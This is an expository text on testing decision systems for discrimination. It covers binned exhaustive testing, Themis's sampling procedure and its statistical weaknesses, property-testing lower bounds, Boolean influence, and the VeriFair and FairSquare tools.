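Binning loses nothing if the system's output is constant within every cell. A real applicant with an income of $43,718.52, for example, has an equivalence class with one member for each combination of protected values. Each member falls in a cell that the tester has run, so it gets the same output as that cell's test value. The real class is therefore mixed exactly when the binned class is. A binned score of zero then proves that the system is causally fair for every income in the range, including untested ones. A score above zero is exact if each cell's weight matches the share of inputs it contains.

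The condition is a little stricter than necessary. The lender that refuses everyone under 25 gives different answers within the 18–39 bin, but the binned score of 0 for sex is still correct because the cutoff is the same for men and women. However, a tester who tries only one age per bin cannot tell whether the cutoff is the same.

A decision tree is a system that satisfies the condition if the tester chooses the right cut points. It is a flow chart of questions, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. Suppose a lender's tree works like this:

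- If income is under $30,000, refuse.
- Otherwise, if income is $60,000 or more, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse applicants under 25 and approve the rest.

The tree has two thresholds for income and one for age. Cutting at those thresholds gives 3 × 2 = 6 cells:

| Income | Under 25 | 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | refuse | refuse |
| $30,000 to just under $60,000 | refuse | approve |
| $60,000 or more | approve | approve |

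Two applicants in the same cell are on the same side of every threshold, so they follow the same path through the tree and get the same decision. Six runs, one per cell, therefore determine the decision for every income and age. With age as the protected attribute, the decision changes with age only in the middle income row, so the causal score is 1/3 if each income bin counts equally and 0.2 if each dollar from $0 to $150,000 counts equally.

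Other cut points can fail even for this simple tree. If a tester cuts income only at $50,000 and uses $25,000 and $100,000 as test values, the tree refuses at every age in the lower bin and approves at every age in the upper one, so the score is 0.

The argument extends to tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, because applicants in the same cell follow the same path through every tree. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two trees, whose four thresholds on two features produce 3 × 3 = 9 regions with one output each. The paper's tool counts every region equally, while the tool in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) measures the share of inputs. The two can therefore give different figures for the same model.

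Hamlet and Taylor doubted that testers could in general obtain perfectly homogeneous classes, since showing that the classes were perfect would already prove the program correct. Decision trees partly avoid this difficulty because a tester can read the thresholds to establish that each cell has only one output, then run a case from each cell to find out what it is. Reading the thresholds requires white-box access. For the program that refuses women aged 36 to 39, the right cut points are 36 and 40, but a tester who sees only approvals at 30 and 55 has no reason to look for them.

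A linear model has no such cut points, because it compares a weighted sum of several features with a single threshold. Suppose a lender adds income and savings, each between $0 and $100,000, and approves men whose total is at least $100,000 and women whose total is at least $101,000. Sex changes the decision only when the total lies between those two figures, which happens for about 1% of all combinations. A tester divides both features into ten equal bins and uses the midpoints ($5,000, $15,000 and so on). In 10 of the 100 combinations of bins, the midpoints add up to exactly $100,000, so the program approves the man and refuses the woman. This gives a binned score of 10%, about ten times the true rate.

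If the lender raises both thresholds by $1,000, the true score is still about 1%. But the lender now refuses both men and women with a total of $100,000 and approves both at the next possible total, $110,000, so the binned score is 0.

Smaller bins reduce the error but don't remove its cause, which is that the output varies within some bins. On a chart of income against savings, the line where the total equals $100,000 runs diagonally through 10 of the 100 squares on a ten-by-ten grid, and through 1,000 of the million squares on a thousand-by-thousand grid. A tester with white-box access doesn't need the grid, since the extra $1,000 for women is visible in the lender's formula.

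The same problem is harder with neural networks. They combine many weighted sums, so the boundary between yes and no can slant and bend, leaving no list of single-feature thresholds to use as bin edges. Zhao and colleagues contrast these continuous boundaries with the finite set of boxes into which a tree ensemble divides its inputs.

The difficulty disappears when every feature already has only a few possible values, such as yes or no. Each cell then contains only one input, so no other input in the cell could produce a different output. Running every case is therefore a proof for any system that always gives the same output for the same input, including a neural network.

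### What a full run costs

The number of cells is the product of the number of bins for each feature. Suppose a tree ensemble uses eight features with 50 thresholds each. Fifty thresholds divide a feature into 51 bins, so there are 51⁸ ≈ 4.6 × 10¹³ cells. At a million cells a second, running them all takes about 17 months.

| Features with 51 bins each | Cells | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
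| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 5 hours |
| 7 | 9.0 × 10¹¹ | 10 days |
| 8 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 17 months |
| 9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 74 years |

More computers help because the runs do not depend on one another. A thousand computers would finish the eight-feature run in about 13 hours. But two more features of the same kind would multiply the work by 2,601, which would more than cancel the gain.

Four hundred thresholds is not unusual. Naik and colleagues trained ensembles of 10 to 100 trees on census data, and each ensemble had between 18 and 712 thresholds. If we spread the thresholds as evenly as possible over eight features, the smallest model has 11,664 cells, which a computer can run in a fraction of a second. The largest has 90⁸ ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁵ cells, which would take 136 years to run.

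Most of this work is redundant. A single tree that used each of 400 thresholds once would have only 401 endpoints, each covering one box of inputs that all get the same output. The grid would divide those 401 boxes into 46 trillion cells. Tools that work with the boxes directly can therefore handle much larger models than a tester who runs every cell.

Testers can save some runs without such tools. If the code shows that a system never reads a feature, they need to try only one value of it. Dropping sex from the loan program, for example, cuts the 24 runs to 12. A tester who needs only one causal score can also stop running a class as soon as two answers differ. This saves nothing on a causally fair system, where answers never differ, so a score of zero takes the most runs to establish.

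The number of features a tester can cover exhaustively depends mainly on the system's speed. The table shows the largest number of features for which a tester can run every case in one day.

| Runs per second | Runs in a day | Yes-or-no features | Features with 10 bins | Features with 51 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (a small model on the tester's own computer) | 86 billion | 36 | 10 | 6 |
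| 1,000 | 86 million | 26 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 (a service that answers over the internet) | 864,000 | 19 | 5 | 3 |

As a rough rule, plain enumeration is practical up to about 10¹¹ cells for a fast model the tester can run locally, and up to about a million for a remote service.

Exhaustive testing over binned features is feasible for some of the systems Galhotra and colleagues tested, although they call exhaustive testing infeasible for nontrivial software. Their census models use 13 features. With five values for each, there are 5¹³ ≈ 1.2 billion combinations, which would take about 20 minutes to run at a million per second. Their credit models use 20 features, so the same test would take about three years. However, five values per feature are far too few to capture every threshold in a typical model, so the 20-minute run would give an exact score for the chosen values but leave the ages and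 incomes between them untested.

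## Estimating the score from random tests

When a full run would take years, a tester can run a random sample of equivalence classes and count the hits, which are the classes where the tester finds a counterexample. The share of sampled classes that are hits is an estimate of the causal discrimination score, and Themis uses this method.

Random inputs also make the test independent of the data used to train the system. Yu (2023), in *FairLay-ML*, tried to repair unfair models by masking values that acted as proxies for race, gender or age, and measured the improvement on the training data. Themis provided a second check, because it generates its own inputs.

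### How Themis samples

The user supplies the program, the input schema, the protected attributes, an acceptable error and a confidence level. Galhotra and colleagues give this procedure for the causal score:

1. Draw a random value for every feature and run the system on the result.
2. Keep the unprotected values and run the system on the other combinations of protected values, one at a time.
3. As soon as an answer differs from the first one, count a hit and leave the class. If all the answers agree, the class is not a hit.
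4. Divide the number of hits by *r*, the number of draws so far, to get *p*.
5. Once *r* has passed a fixed minimum, compute the error *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*). Stop if it is below the acceptable error, and otherwise draw again.

A fixed maximum number of draws also ends the run. In that case Themis returns *p* even if the error is still too large.

The square root in step 5 is the standard error, an estimate of how far *p* typically differs from the true score. The multiplier *z* depends on the confidence level and comes from the normal distribution. It is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.576 for 99%.

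Suppose race is the protected attribute in the loan program, and the first draw is a blue woman earning $75,000, whom the program refuses. It also refuses a purple woman with the same income but approves a green one. The different decisions make this class a hit, so Themis goes to the next draw without testing an orange woman. If the next draw is a man earning $120,000 and the program approves him for all four races, that class is not a hit. After two draws, *p* is 0.5.

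The number of draws that the stopping rule demands depends on *p*. These are the figures for an acceptable error of 0.05 at 99% confidence:

| Share of hits, *p* | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 664 |
| 0.67 (the loan program, for race) | 590 |
| 0.11 | 260 |
| 0.01 | 27 |
| 0 | none beyond the minimum |

The rule requires the most draws when hits and misses are evenly split, so 664 draws are always enough at these settings. Stopping as soon as the formula allows makes the true confidence somewhat lower than the stated confidence.

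A draw usually takes more than one run of the system. In a mixed class of the loan program, two races get a yes and two get a no, so Themis needs an average of 2.3 runs to find a difference if it tries the races in random order. In a class where all four races get the same answer, it needs four runs.

For the group score, Themis fixes one combination of protected values at a time, draws the other features at random and estimates the approval rate for that combination. Angell and colleagues report a run on the loan program in which the sampled group score for income was 50.4%, compared with an exact score of 50%, and the sampled causal score for race was 66.9%, compared with an exact score of 66.7%.

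### Stored answers

Themis caches the system's answer to each input and reuses it when the same input comes up again. The same test can therefore be used for both the group and causal scores, and for different sets of protected attributes. This is safe only if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. If answers vary at random, the cache keeps only the first one.

The loan program has 24 inputs, which form six equivalence classes when race is protected. Random draws take about 15 tries on average to reach all six. Themis has then classified every class, and a simple count would give exactly 4/6. The published procedure instead continues for several hundred more draws, answers nearly all of them from the cache, and returns an estimate that is probably slightly off. For a small schema, it is therefore better to list the classes and count them.

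Two random draws from a schema with a billion inputs almost never match, so the cache saves little unless the tester deliberately reuses the stored classes.

### Searching sets of attributes

Themis can also look for every set of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold. The number of non-empty sets grows quickly, from 8,191 with 13 attributes to more than a million with 20.

Pruning reduces this work. Themis tests single attributes first, then pairs, then larger sets. When a set's score exceeds the threshold, it skips every larger set that contains that set, because adding protected attributes never lowers the score.

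Shared counterexamples explain this for the causal score but not for the group score. Suppose the program approves 40% of purple applicants, and the tester adds sex to the protected list. The 40% is an average of the rates for purple men and purple women, so one of those rates is at least 40% and the other is at most 40%. Splitting a group therefore never lowers the highest rate or raises the lowest, so the difference between them cannot shrink.

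In the loan program, sex, race and income form seven non-empty sets. With a threshold of 50%, Themis tests the three single attributes and finds causal scores of about 0 for sex, 0.67 for race and 1 for income. The other four sets all contain race or income, which already exceed the threshold, so Themis can skip them.

Galhotra and colleagues measured how much pruning reduces the number of tests at a threshold of 75%. In one case, it cut the number for the group score from 7,033,150 to 672. Pruning reduced the number by an average factor of 2,849 for the group score and 148 for the causal score, but a few extreme cases dominate these averages. The geometric means, which are less sensitive to extremes, are 151 and 26.

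Pruning reduces the number of tests only when there are sets that exceed the threshold. For one decision tree trained on census data, it cut the causal tests only from 235,625 to 200,528. A causally fair system has nothing to prune, so pruning does not help a tester who hopes to show that the score is zero.

### The 2017 evaluation

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 trained systems, using two data sets that were already standard in fairness research. One holds US census records for about 45,000 people, from which the systems predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other holds records of 1,000 German borrowers, whom the systems classified as good or bad credit risks.

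Eight of the systems came from four standard learning methods, each trained once on each data set. The other twelve came from four methods designed to prevent discrimination, each trained three times: on the credit data to be fair on gender, on the census data to be fair on gender, and on the census data to be fair on race.

The decision tree with a causal score of 11.27% for gender is one of these twelve, trained on the census data to be fair on gender. Its group score for gender was 0.52%. If we take those figures as exact, the tree favoured one gender in about 5.9% of classes and the other in about 5.4%, so the two biases almost cancelled out in the group score. The same tree had a causal score of 38.40% for race. When the method was set to be fair on race instead, the score for race was 1.78%.

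One of the standard systems had a causal score of 98.1% for country and race together. A class for this pair has one member for every combination of country and race, so one combination with a different output is enough to make the class mixed. This is why attributes with many values tend to have high scores.

Galhotra and colleagues found no clear evidence that the methods designed for fairness did better. The standard methods usually discriminated less, except for logistic regression. These results are historical, since the systems date from 2017 or earlier. The percentages describe random combinations of values from the schema, so they do not show that the tree's answer would change for 11% of the people in the census if their gender were changed.

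A single hit proves that one of these systems discriminates, regardless of the quality of the statistics. Conclusions drawn from the low scores in the same table do depend on that quality, and the table contains signs of how imprecise its figures are.

### Group scores above causal scores

The rule that the exact group score never exceeds the exact causal score has a short proof. Let *a* and *b* be the protected values with the highest and lowest approval rates. If the schema allows every combination of values, each of the *N* equivalence classes has exactly one member with *a* and one with *b*. Suppose the system approves the *a* member in *A* classes and the *b* member in *B* classes. Then

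group score = *A*/*N* − *B*/*N* = (*A* − *B*)/*N*.

The *a* member gets a yes in *A* classes, and the *b* member also gets a yes in at most *B* of them. The other classes, of which there are at least *A* − *B*, are mixed because the *b* member gets a no. The causal score is therefore at least (*A* − *B*)/*N*.

The sampled scores that Galhotra and colleagues report break this rule at least seven times:

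| System | Data | Trained to be fair on | Score for | Group | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (logistic regression) | census | race | gender | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| A (logistic regression) | census | race | race | 2.10% | 1.13% |
| B (decision tree) | census | race | race | 2.28% | 1.78% |
| B (decision tree) | census | race | gender | 5.84% | 5.80% |
| C (naive Bayes) | census | race | gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
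| F (standard method) | census | nothing | race | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| G (logistic regression) | credit | nothing | gender | 3.94% | 2.41% |

These scores cannot all be exact. In the first row, the group score is 1.70 percentage points too high relative to the causal score, so at least one of the two is off by 0.85 points or more. For the decision tree trained to be fair on gender, two of the tables also give different causal scores for race, 38.40% and 36.6%.

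Sampling error is the natural explanation. Themis estimates the two scores from separate random draws, so the estimates need not satisfy the inequality. The group score also tends to come out too high, because it is the difference between the largest and smallest of several noisy rates. Suppose a program ignores race and approves half of all applicants, and the tester makes 664 draws for each race. The sampled group score will average about 2.2% with two races and about 4.5% with five, although the exact score is 0 in both cases.

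Themis applies the stopping rule to each group's approval rate, so the stated error is for a single rate. The difference between two rates has a larger error. If each rate has a margin of 5 points at 99% confidence, their difference has a margin of about 7 points.

A tester can avoid these reversals by running every member of each sampled class and computing both scores from those same classes. The proof then applies to the sample, with *N* as the number of sampled classes. If the group score is still higher, the test has a bug.

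### A run without hits

The stopping rule fails when there are no hits. In that case *p* is 0, and the computed error is

*z*·√(0 × 1/*r*) = 0

for every *r*. Zero is below any error the user could have chosen, so the run stops as soon as it passes the minimum number of draws. A user who tightens the acceptable error from 0.05 to 0.0001 gets no additional tests. Angell and colleagues mention that Themis can report the exact error bound it reached, which by this formula would be zero.

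The formula estimates the variation between runs from the variation within one run. A sample without hits contains no variation, but this does not mean that another sample would also have no hits. (The same thing happens at the other end, when every class is a hit.)

We can calculate the correct bound directly. Suppose the true score is *s*. A random class then has a probability of 1 − *s* of not being a hit, and *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For 99% confidence, we rule out every value of *s* that would make such a run less than 1% likely. More generally, with *α* as the accepted risk of error, the largest value that survives satisfies (1 − *s*)ⁿ = *α*, so

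upper confidence bound = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

If the true score is above this bound, the chance of seeing no hits is less than *α*. For large *n* the bound is close to ln(1/*α*)/*n*, which is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence and 4.6/*n* at 99%.

| Draws, all without a hit | Upper bound at 95% | Upper bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 664 | 0.45% | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
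| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% |
| 46,050 | 0.0065% | 0.010% |

How much this matters depends on the minimum number of draws. If it is at least 90, a run without hits places the score below 5% with 99% confidence, so a user who asked for an error of 0.05 gets it, although the computed error of zero is still wrong. With a minimum of 30, the user loses that guarantee, because a system with a true score of 10% would pass without a hit in 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4.2% of runs, about four times the 1% that the confidence level allows.

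Galhotra and colleagues do not say what the minimum was, and their printed procedure includes both it and the maximum only as named constants without values. The code is public and was last updated in August 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Its constants may differ from those used for the 2017 scores, because Angell and colleagues describe the released version 2.0 as building on an early prototype.

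The pruning results suggest that the minimum may have been small. For one credit system, the entire causal search took 72 tests. Pruning cannot skip any of the 20 single attributes, because none of them contains another, so they received fewer than four tests each on average. If this reading of the counts is correct, a run without hits could end after a few draws. But the reading may be wrong, because the reported count for another credit system with 20 attributes is 10 tests at a threshold of 60%, which is fewer than one per attribute and too few for the procedure as printed.

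### The claim to "verify"

Galhotra and colleagues write that Themis was able to "verify that many of the software instances do not discriminate against race and gender". They presumably mean the lowest scores in their table. Six of the 20 systems have a causal score for gender of "<0.01%". Two of the six were trained to be fair on gender, and the other four came from standard methods.

A tester needs 46,050 draws without a hit to support the claim that the score is below 0.01% at 99% confidence, because that is the smallest *n* for which 0.9999ⁿ is at most 1%. At 95% confidence, 29,956 draws are enough. If any draw is a hit, the tester needs more draws.

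Galhotra and colleagues state their confidence level (99%) and error margin (0.05) for the pruning experiment, but not for the table of scores. If they used the same settings for both, the formula never required more than 664 draws. Even 664 draws without finding discrimination would show only that the score was below 0.69% at 99% confidence, and that limit is 69 times the printed one.

If the settings were the same for every row, the reversed rows make it hard to believe that the table of scores used a much higher minimum. With a minimum of 46,050 draws, the logistic regression with scores of 8.90% and 7.20% would have had at least that many for its causal score and for each gender's approval rate. The difference between the two scores would then have a standard deviation of at most about 0.35 points. A reversal of 1.70 points would be nearly five standard deviations beyond what the inequality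 allows, which would almost never happen by chance.

However, the same six systems have group scores below 0.01%, and two independent estimates of an approval rate rarely agree so closely. If the rate is near 50%, the tester would need about 50 million draws per group for the estimates to typically agree within 0.01 percentage points. More likely, these systems gave almost every random applicant the same answer, or the tests for both genders used the same random applicants. In the first case, the scores may be low mainly because random inputs rarely came near the point where the decision changes.

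These clues don't fully establish the settings, and readers shouldn't have to reconstruct them. A report of a sampled zero should state the number of classes drawn and the number of hits, so that readers can calculate the bound. The six systems may be causally fair with respect to gender, but "verify" is too strong a word for the evidence, and would be even after 46,050 draws. On a schema with a billion classes, a score of 0.01% means that the protected attribute can change the decision in 100,000 of them.

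### Testing many sets at once

A confidence level of 99% applies to one score. If a tester estimates 100 scores at that level, on average about one interval will miss the true score, and the tester will not know which one. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 intervals contain their true scores is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The search for discriminating sets involves many more scores than that. Galhotra and colleagues do not state how many sets they tested, but they probably tested the 377 sets of one, two or three attributes that can be chosen from 13. Without pruning, several of the census systems needed 235,625 causal tests, which is exactly 377 × 625, and 625 is the number of draws that the error formula gives for *p* = 0.5 if *z* is rounded to 2.5.

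The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk among the scores. If the accepted risk of any error in 377 scores is 1%, each score gets 1%/377, or about 0.0027%. This works even if the errors are related, as they will be when the tests share a cache. The last column of the table shows how many hit-free draws per set would support "below 0.01%" for all the sets together.

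| Sets tested | Expected misses at 99% each | Chance of no miss, if independent | Hit-free draws per set for a joint 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 46,050 |
| 13 (single attributes) | 0.13 | 88% | 71,700 |
| 377 (up to three of 13) | 3.8 | 2.3% | 105,400 |
| 8,191 (every set of 13) | 82 | practically 0 | 136,200 |

Correcting for testing 377 sets instead of one raises the number of draws per set by a factor of only 2.3, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the risk. The total number of draws rises much more unless the tester reuses the same draws for every set.

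The correction matters most when someone picks the best result. Suppose a vendor tests 13 attributes with 664 draws each, and every attribute has a true score of 0.69%. Each attribute has about a 1% chance of producing no hits, so if the draws are independent, there is a 12% chance that at least one will produce none. The vendor could then advertise that attribute with a bound of 0.69% "at 99% confidence" and leave out the other twelve.

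An estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold even when its interval contains the true score. With a threshold of 75% and a margin of 5 points at 99% confidence, a set with a true score of 74% has about a 30% chance of being estimated above 75%. Themis would then list the set and skip every larger set that contains it. The harm here is limited, because the larger sets also score at least 74%. But the list as a whole can easily be wrong about sets near the threshold, even when every estimate is within the margin.

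## What a random sample can and cannot guarantee

Each additional test that finds no discrimination lowers the upper confidence bound on the score, but the bound never reaches zero. Better statistics or better-chosen inputs cannot close that gap for a tester who can only run the system and knows nothing about how it works.

### One discriminating class in a billion

A causally fair system with *N* equivalence classes has a score of 0. A copy that gives one member of one class the opposite answer has a score of 1/*N*. A tester receives one of the two systems, may examine *q* classes by running every member of each, and then has to say "fair" or "unfair".

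1. Suppose the tester has the original. The tests cover at most *q* classes. If we pick the class to alter at random, without regard to the tester's plans, the chance that it is among those classes is at most *q*/*N*.
2. If it is not among them, the copy gives the same answers as the original to all of these tests. A tester who has the copy therefore runs the same tests and reaches the same verdict.
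3. The probability of the verdict "fair" can thus differ between the two systems by at most *q*/*N*.
4. A tester who errs with probability at most *δ* on each system says "fair" with probability at least 1 − *δ* for the original and at most *δ* for the copy. These differ by at least 1 − 2*δ*, so *q* ≥ (1 − 2*δ*)*N*.

The argument also covers testers who choose tests at random or based on earlier answers, because step 2 holds for any given sequence of random choices. Concentrating on suspicious classes doesn't help in the worst case, because it makes a violation elsewhere easier to miss.

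If there are a billion classes and the tester tests a million of them, the tester finds the violation 0.1% of the time. To keep the error rate at or below 1% on both the fair system and its unfair copy, the tester must test at least 980 million classes. Even an error rate of one in three on each system requires 333 million. A tester who reports "unfair" only after finding a counterexample must test 990 million classes to catch the unfair copy 99% of the time.

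Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, uses the same kind of argument for a simpler question, whether a string of *n* bits contains more ones than zeros. For an algorithm that reads *q* of the bits, the probability of answering yes differs by at most *q*/*n* between a string with just enough ones for a majority and a string with one too few. The algorithm therefore has to read at least a third of the string to be right two times in three.

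### What a few thousand tests do establish

Property testing, the field that Goldreich's notes introduce, avoids this limit by solving an easier problem. An object is *ε*-far from a property if more than a fraction *ε* of its values would have to change for it to have the property. A property tester must usually accept objects that have the property and usually reject those that are *ε*-far from it. It may accept or reject objects that fall in between.

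Random causal tests can answer a question of this kind. The zero-hit bound, which is the upper confidence bound for a run without hits, also gives the number of tests needed. A run of *n* draws without a hit shows that the score is below *ε*, with an error probability of at most *δ*, once

*n* ≥ ln(1/*δ*)/*ε*.

The tester has to fix the sample size *n* in advance. The formula does not include the number of classes, so a few thousand tests are as informative about a trillion classes as about a million.

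| Claim about a system with a billion classes | Discriminating classes the claim allows | Hit-free tests needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 1% | just under 10 million | 459 |
| Score below 0.1% | just under 1 million | 4,603 |
| Score below 0.01% | just under 100,000 | 46,050 |
| Score below 0.0001% | just under 1,000 | 4.6 million |
| Score of 0 | none | 990 million, without repeats |

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) use the same formula for what they call feature sensitivity, the share of input pairs whose answer changes when one feature changes. They add that no finite number of queries gives a guarantee when the true value lies between 0 and *ε*.

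Goldreich lists several situations in which an approximate answer is useful. In one, objects close to having the property are good enough. That seems doubtful for discrimination, because an applicant in one of the remaining classes gains nothing from the fair treatment of everyone else. In another, the approximate test comes first, and a slow exact decision follows only if the object passes. This suits fairness well, because it makes sense to run 4,603 tests in a second before starting an exhaustive run that takes a month. In a third, every object either has the property or is far from it, which can happen when the tester knows what kind of model is inside the system.

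### The score as an influence

Theorists studied the causal score, under the name "influence", long before fairness testing existed. A Boolean function takes a list of yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no. *Influence and Stability* (Bun, 2022) defines an input as pivotal if flipping it changes the answer, and its influence as the probability that it is pivotal when all the inputs are random. When the protected attribute has two values, flipping it produces the only other member of the equivalence class, so the attribute's influence equals its causal score.

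The score also determines how far the system is from the nearest causally fair one. A fair system must give both members of every class the same answer, so it differs from the original system on at least one member of each mixed class. It need not differ in the other classes, so the nearest fair system differs on exactly half as many inputs as the score counts. *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (Bao, Gao and Yao, 2026) proves the general version of this relation for use in quantum algorithms. Anyone who applies a theorem about "*ε*-far" functions needs to account for this factor of two, since a system with a score of 0.1% is only 0.05% away from fairness.

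With more than two protected values, the factor varies. In each mixed class of the loan program, two races get a yes and two get a no, so a repair has to change two of the four answers. If only one of the four races got a different answer, changing that one would be enough.

An exercise in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) is to prove that an input variable's influence is at most twice the rate of the rarer answer. A lender that refuses 0.1% of all inputs therefore cannot have a causal discrimination score for sex above 0.2%, even if it refuses only women and refuses them because they are women.

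As another exercise shows, half of the inputs counted in the score are refused but would be approved if the attribute were flipped. With a score of 0.1%, the lender therefore refuses 0.05% of inputs because of sex. That is one refusal in twenty if the lender refuses 1% of inputs, but every refusal if it refuses only 0.05%. A report of a low score should therefore also state the refusal rate.

A third exercise can be read as a lender's scorecard with six yes-or-no features worth 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 points, and 58 points needed for approval. Any two of the first three features are enough, since the weakest pair gives 59 points. One of them is never enough, even with all of the last three, because 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56. The last three features therefore have no influence on the decision. If the lender gave 21 points for being a man, more than a third of the points required, the scorecard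 would still be causally fair with respect to sex.

Influence can also be computed from a function's Fourier coefficients, which measure how closely the output follows each combination of inputs. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) uses queries to find the largest coefficients and estimates fairness from them. The estimate is again approximate, with a stated probability of error.

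### Knowing the kind of model

The lower bound of (1 − 2*δ*)*N* holds when the copy can be any program. Some kinds of model cannot discriminate in only one class out of a billion, so a tester who knows the system is one of these can conclude more from the same tests.

Suppose a vendor keeps a decision tree secret but guarantees that it asks at most five yes-or-no questions about any applicant. If sex changes the decision for some applicant, the paths for the male and female versions of that applicant split at the question about sex. Each path contains at most four other questions, so together they involve at most eight other features. The tree treats all classes that agree on those eight features the same way, so at least 1 class in 2⁸ = 256 is mixed. If the vendor's guarantee is true, the score is therefore either 0 or at least 0.39%, and 1,177 random draws that find no mixed class show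 with 99% confidence that it is 0.

For linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the features, Yadav and colleagues need only one query to determine whether the protected feature has any weight, provided that the model's owner answers truthfully. In their audit, the owner returns each decision with a counterfactual explanation, which is the nearest input that would get a different answer. The direction from the original input to this neighbour is the direction of the weights. If both inputs have the same value for the protected feature, the weight of that feature is zero.

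This auditor treats every feature as a number that can take any value, which can affect its findings. It would report that the scorecard above is sensitive to sex because sex has a nonzero effect on the score (21 points), even though sex changes none of the decisions for the 64 possible applicants.

### Checking after every test

The formula for *n* holds only if the tester fixes the number of tests beforehand. Suppose a system has a score of exactly 1%. A batch of 459 draws has about a 1% chance of containing no hits, consistent with 99% confidence. If the tester discards every batch that contains a hit and starts again, the chance of getting a clean batch is about 10% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the attempts continue. The 99% confidence level therefore doesn't apply to a batch that the tester reports because it was clean.

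Checking a single growing sample after every draw causes the same problem more slowly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, guarantees that the average of *n* draws lies within *ε* of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2*nε*²). This holds for any one *n*. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, point out that if a tester relies on two such estimates, the bound on the chance that at least one misses its margin doubles. If the tester keeps checking forever, an estimate will almost certainly fall outside its margin at some point, and a rule that stops at the first convenient result may stop then. Bastani and colleagues criticise Themis for ignoring this problem and for using statistical tests that are exact only in the limit of large samples.

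Their own tool, VeriFair, uses a margin that holds whenever the tester stops:

*ε*(*δ*, *n*) = √{[0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ *n* + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/*δ*)] ÷ *n*}.

The first term accounts for the unlimited checking. It grows very slowly, with the logarithm of a logarithm. After 10,000 draws at 99% confidence, the margin is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 from Hoeffding's inequality for a sample size fixed in advance.

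VeriFair repeatedly draws people at random from a population model (a program that generates realistic applicants), runs the system on them, and updates the estimated rates and margins. It stops when the claim is either true for every value within the margins or false for every one.

One example in the paper is a hiring program that accepts anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. In the population model, men average 15 years of experience and women 10. We calculate that the program accepts 97.8% of the men and 84.5% of the women. The ratio of 0.86 satisfies the US guideline that the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher. With an allowed error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair would need roughly 17,000 simulated applicants of each sex to confirm this. The program's causal score for sex is 0 because the program does not use sex in its decisions.

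### The neural network result and FairSquare

The paper's best-known result concerns a neural network that decides whether a sketch shows a dog. Together with the networks that generate the sketches, it has about 16 million parameters. Bastani and colleagues tested whether the network recognises dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn by Americans. VeriFair, run with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, finished in 697 seconds according to the introduction, or in 606 seconds with 28,000 samples according to the results section.

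The verdict was "unfair". The true ratio was about 0.59, far below the required 0.85, which helps explain why the run finished quickly. When Bastani and colleagues lowered the requirement to 0.60, the run took 84 hours. With the requirement at 0.59, it had not finished after 96 hours.

FairSquare, an earlier tool described in *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), calculates the rates instead of sampling them. An SMT solver finds boxes of inputs, each defined by a range for every feature, in which the program approves every input. The population model gives the probability that an input falls in each box. The total probability of non-overlapping approved boxes is a lower bound on the approval rate. Subtracting the total probability of non-overlapping rejected boxes from 1 gives an upper bound.

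For the lender that approves men whose income and savings, each between $0 and $100,000, add up to at least $100,000, the true approval rate for men is 50% if all combinations are equally likely. The largest box containing only approvals has both amounts above $50,000 and covers 25% of the combinations, which gives a lower bound of 25%. Two smaller boxes beside it raise that bound to 37.5%, and four more raise it to 43.75%. Matching boxes of rejections lower the upper bound from 75% to 62.5% and then to 56.25%. Seven boxes of approvals therefore prove with certainty that the rate is above 40%, but no finite number of boxes would prove that it is at least 50%.

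*Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) describes how FairSquare, when checking a ratio between two groups, tracks eight such bounds and stops when they are tight enough to decide whether the program is fair. Another party can check the boxes, so they serve as a certificate. VeriFair produces no comparable certificate, although anyone with the system can repeat the run on new samples.

Bastani and colleagues ran both tools on the 39 small problems in FairSquare's benchmark, with a 15-minute limit. The largest neural network in the benchmark had two hidden units.

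| | VeriFair | FairSquare |
|---|---|---|
| Problems finished | 39 | 35 |
| Problems on which it was faster | 30 | 9 |
| Chance of a wrong verdict | at most 10⁻¹⁰ | none |
| Access needed | running the system | the program's code, without unbounded loops |

The tools agreed on all 35 problems that both finished. Both check group rates here, not causal scores.

### A threshold of zero

VeriFair accepts black-box systems and many kinds of claim, so a tester could use it to check whether the causal score is at most 0. VeriFair rewrites every claim as "some quantity is at least 0", and it is guaranteed to finish only if the true quantity is not exactly 0. Here the quantity is 0 minus the score, which is exactly 0 whenever the system is causally fair. VeriFair can return "true" only if its estimate of this quantity is at least as large as its margin, which is always positive. The estimate can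 never be above 0, so on a fair system the run never ends.

Bastani and colleagues call such cases unlikely. They are right about group rates, since one approval rate is unlikely to be exactly 80% of another. But a careful developer aims for a causal score of exactly zero.

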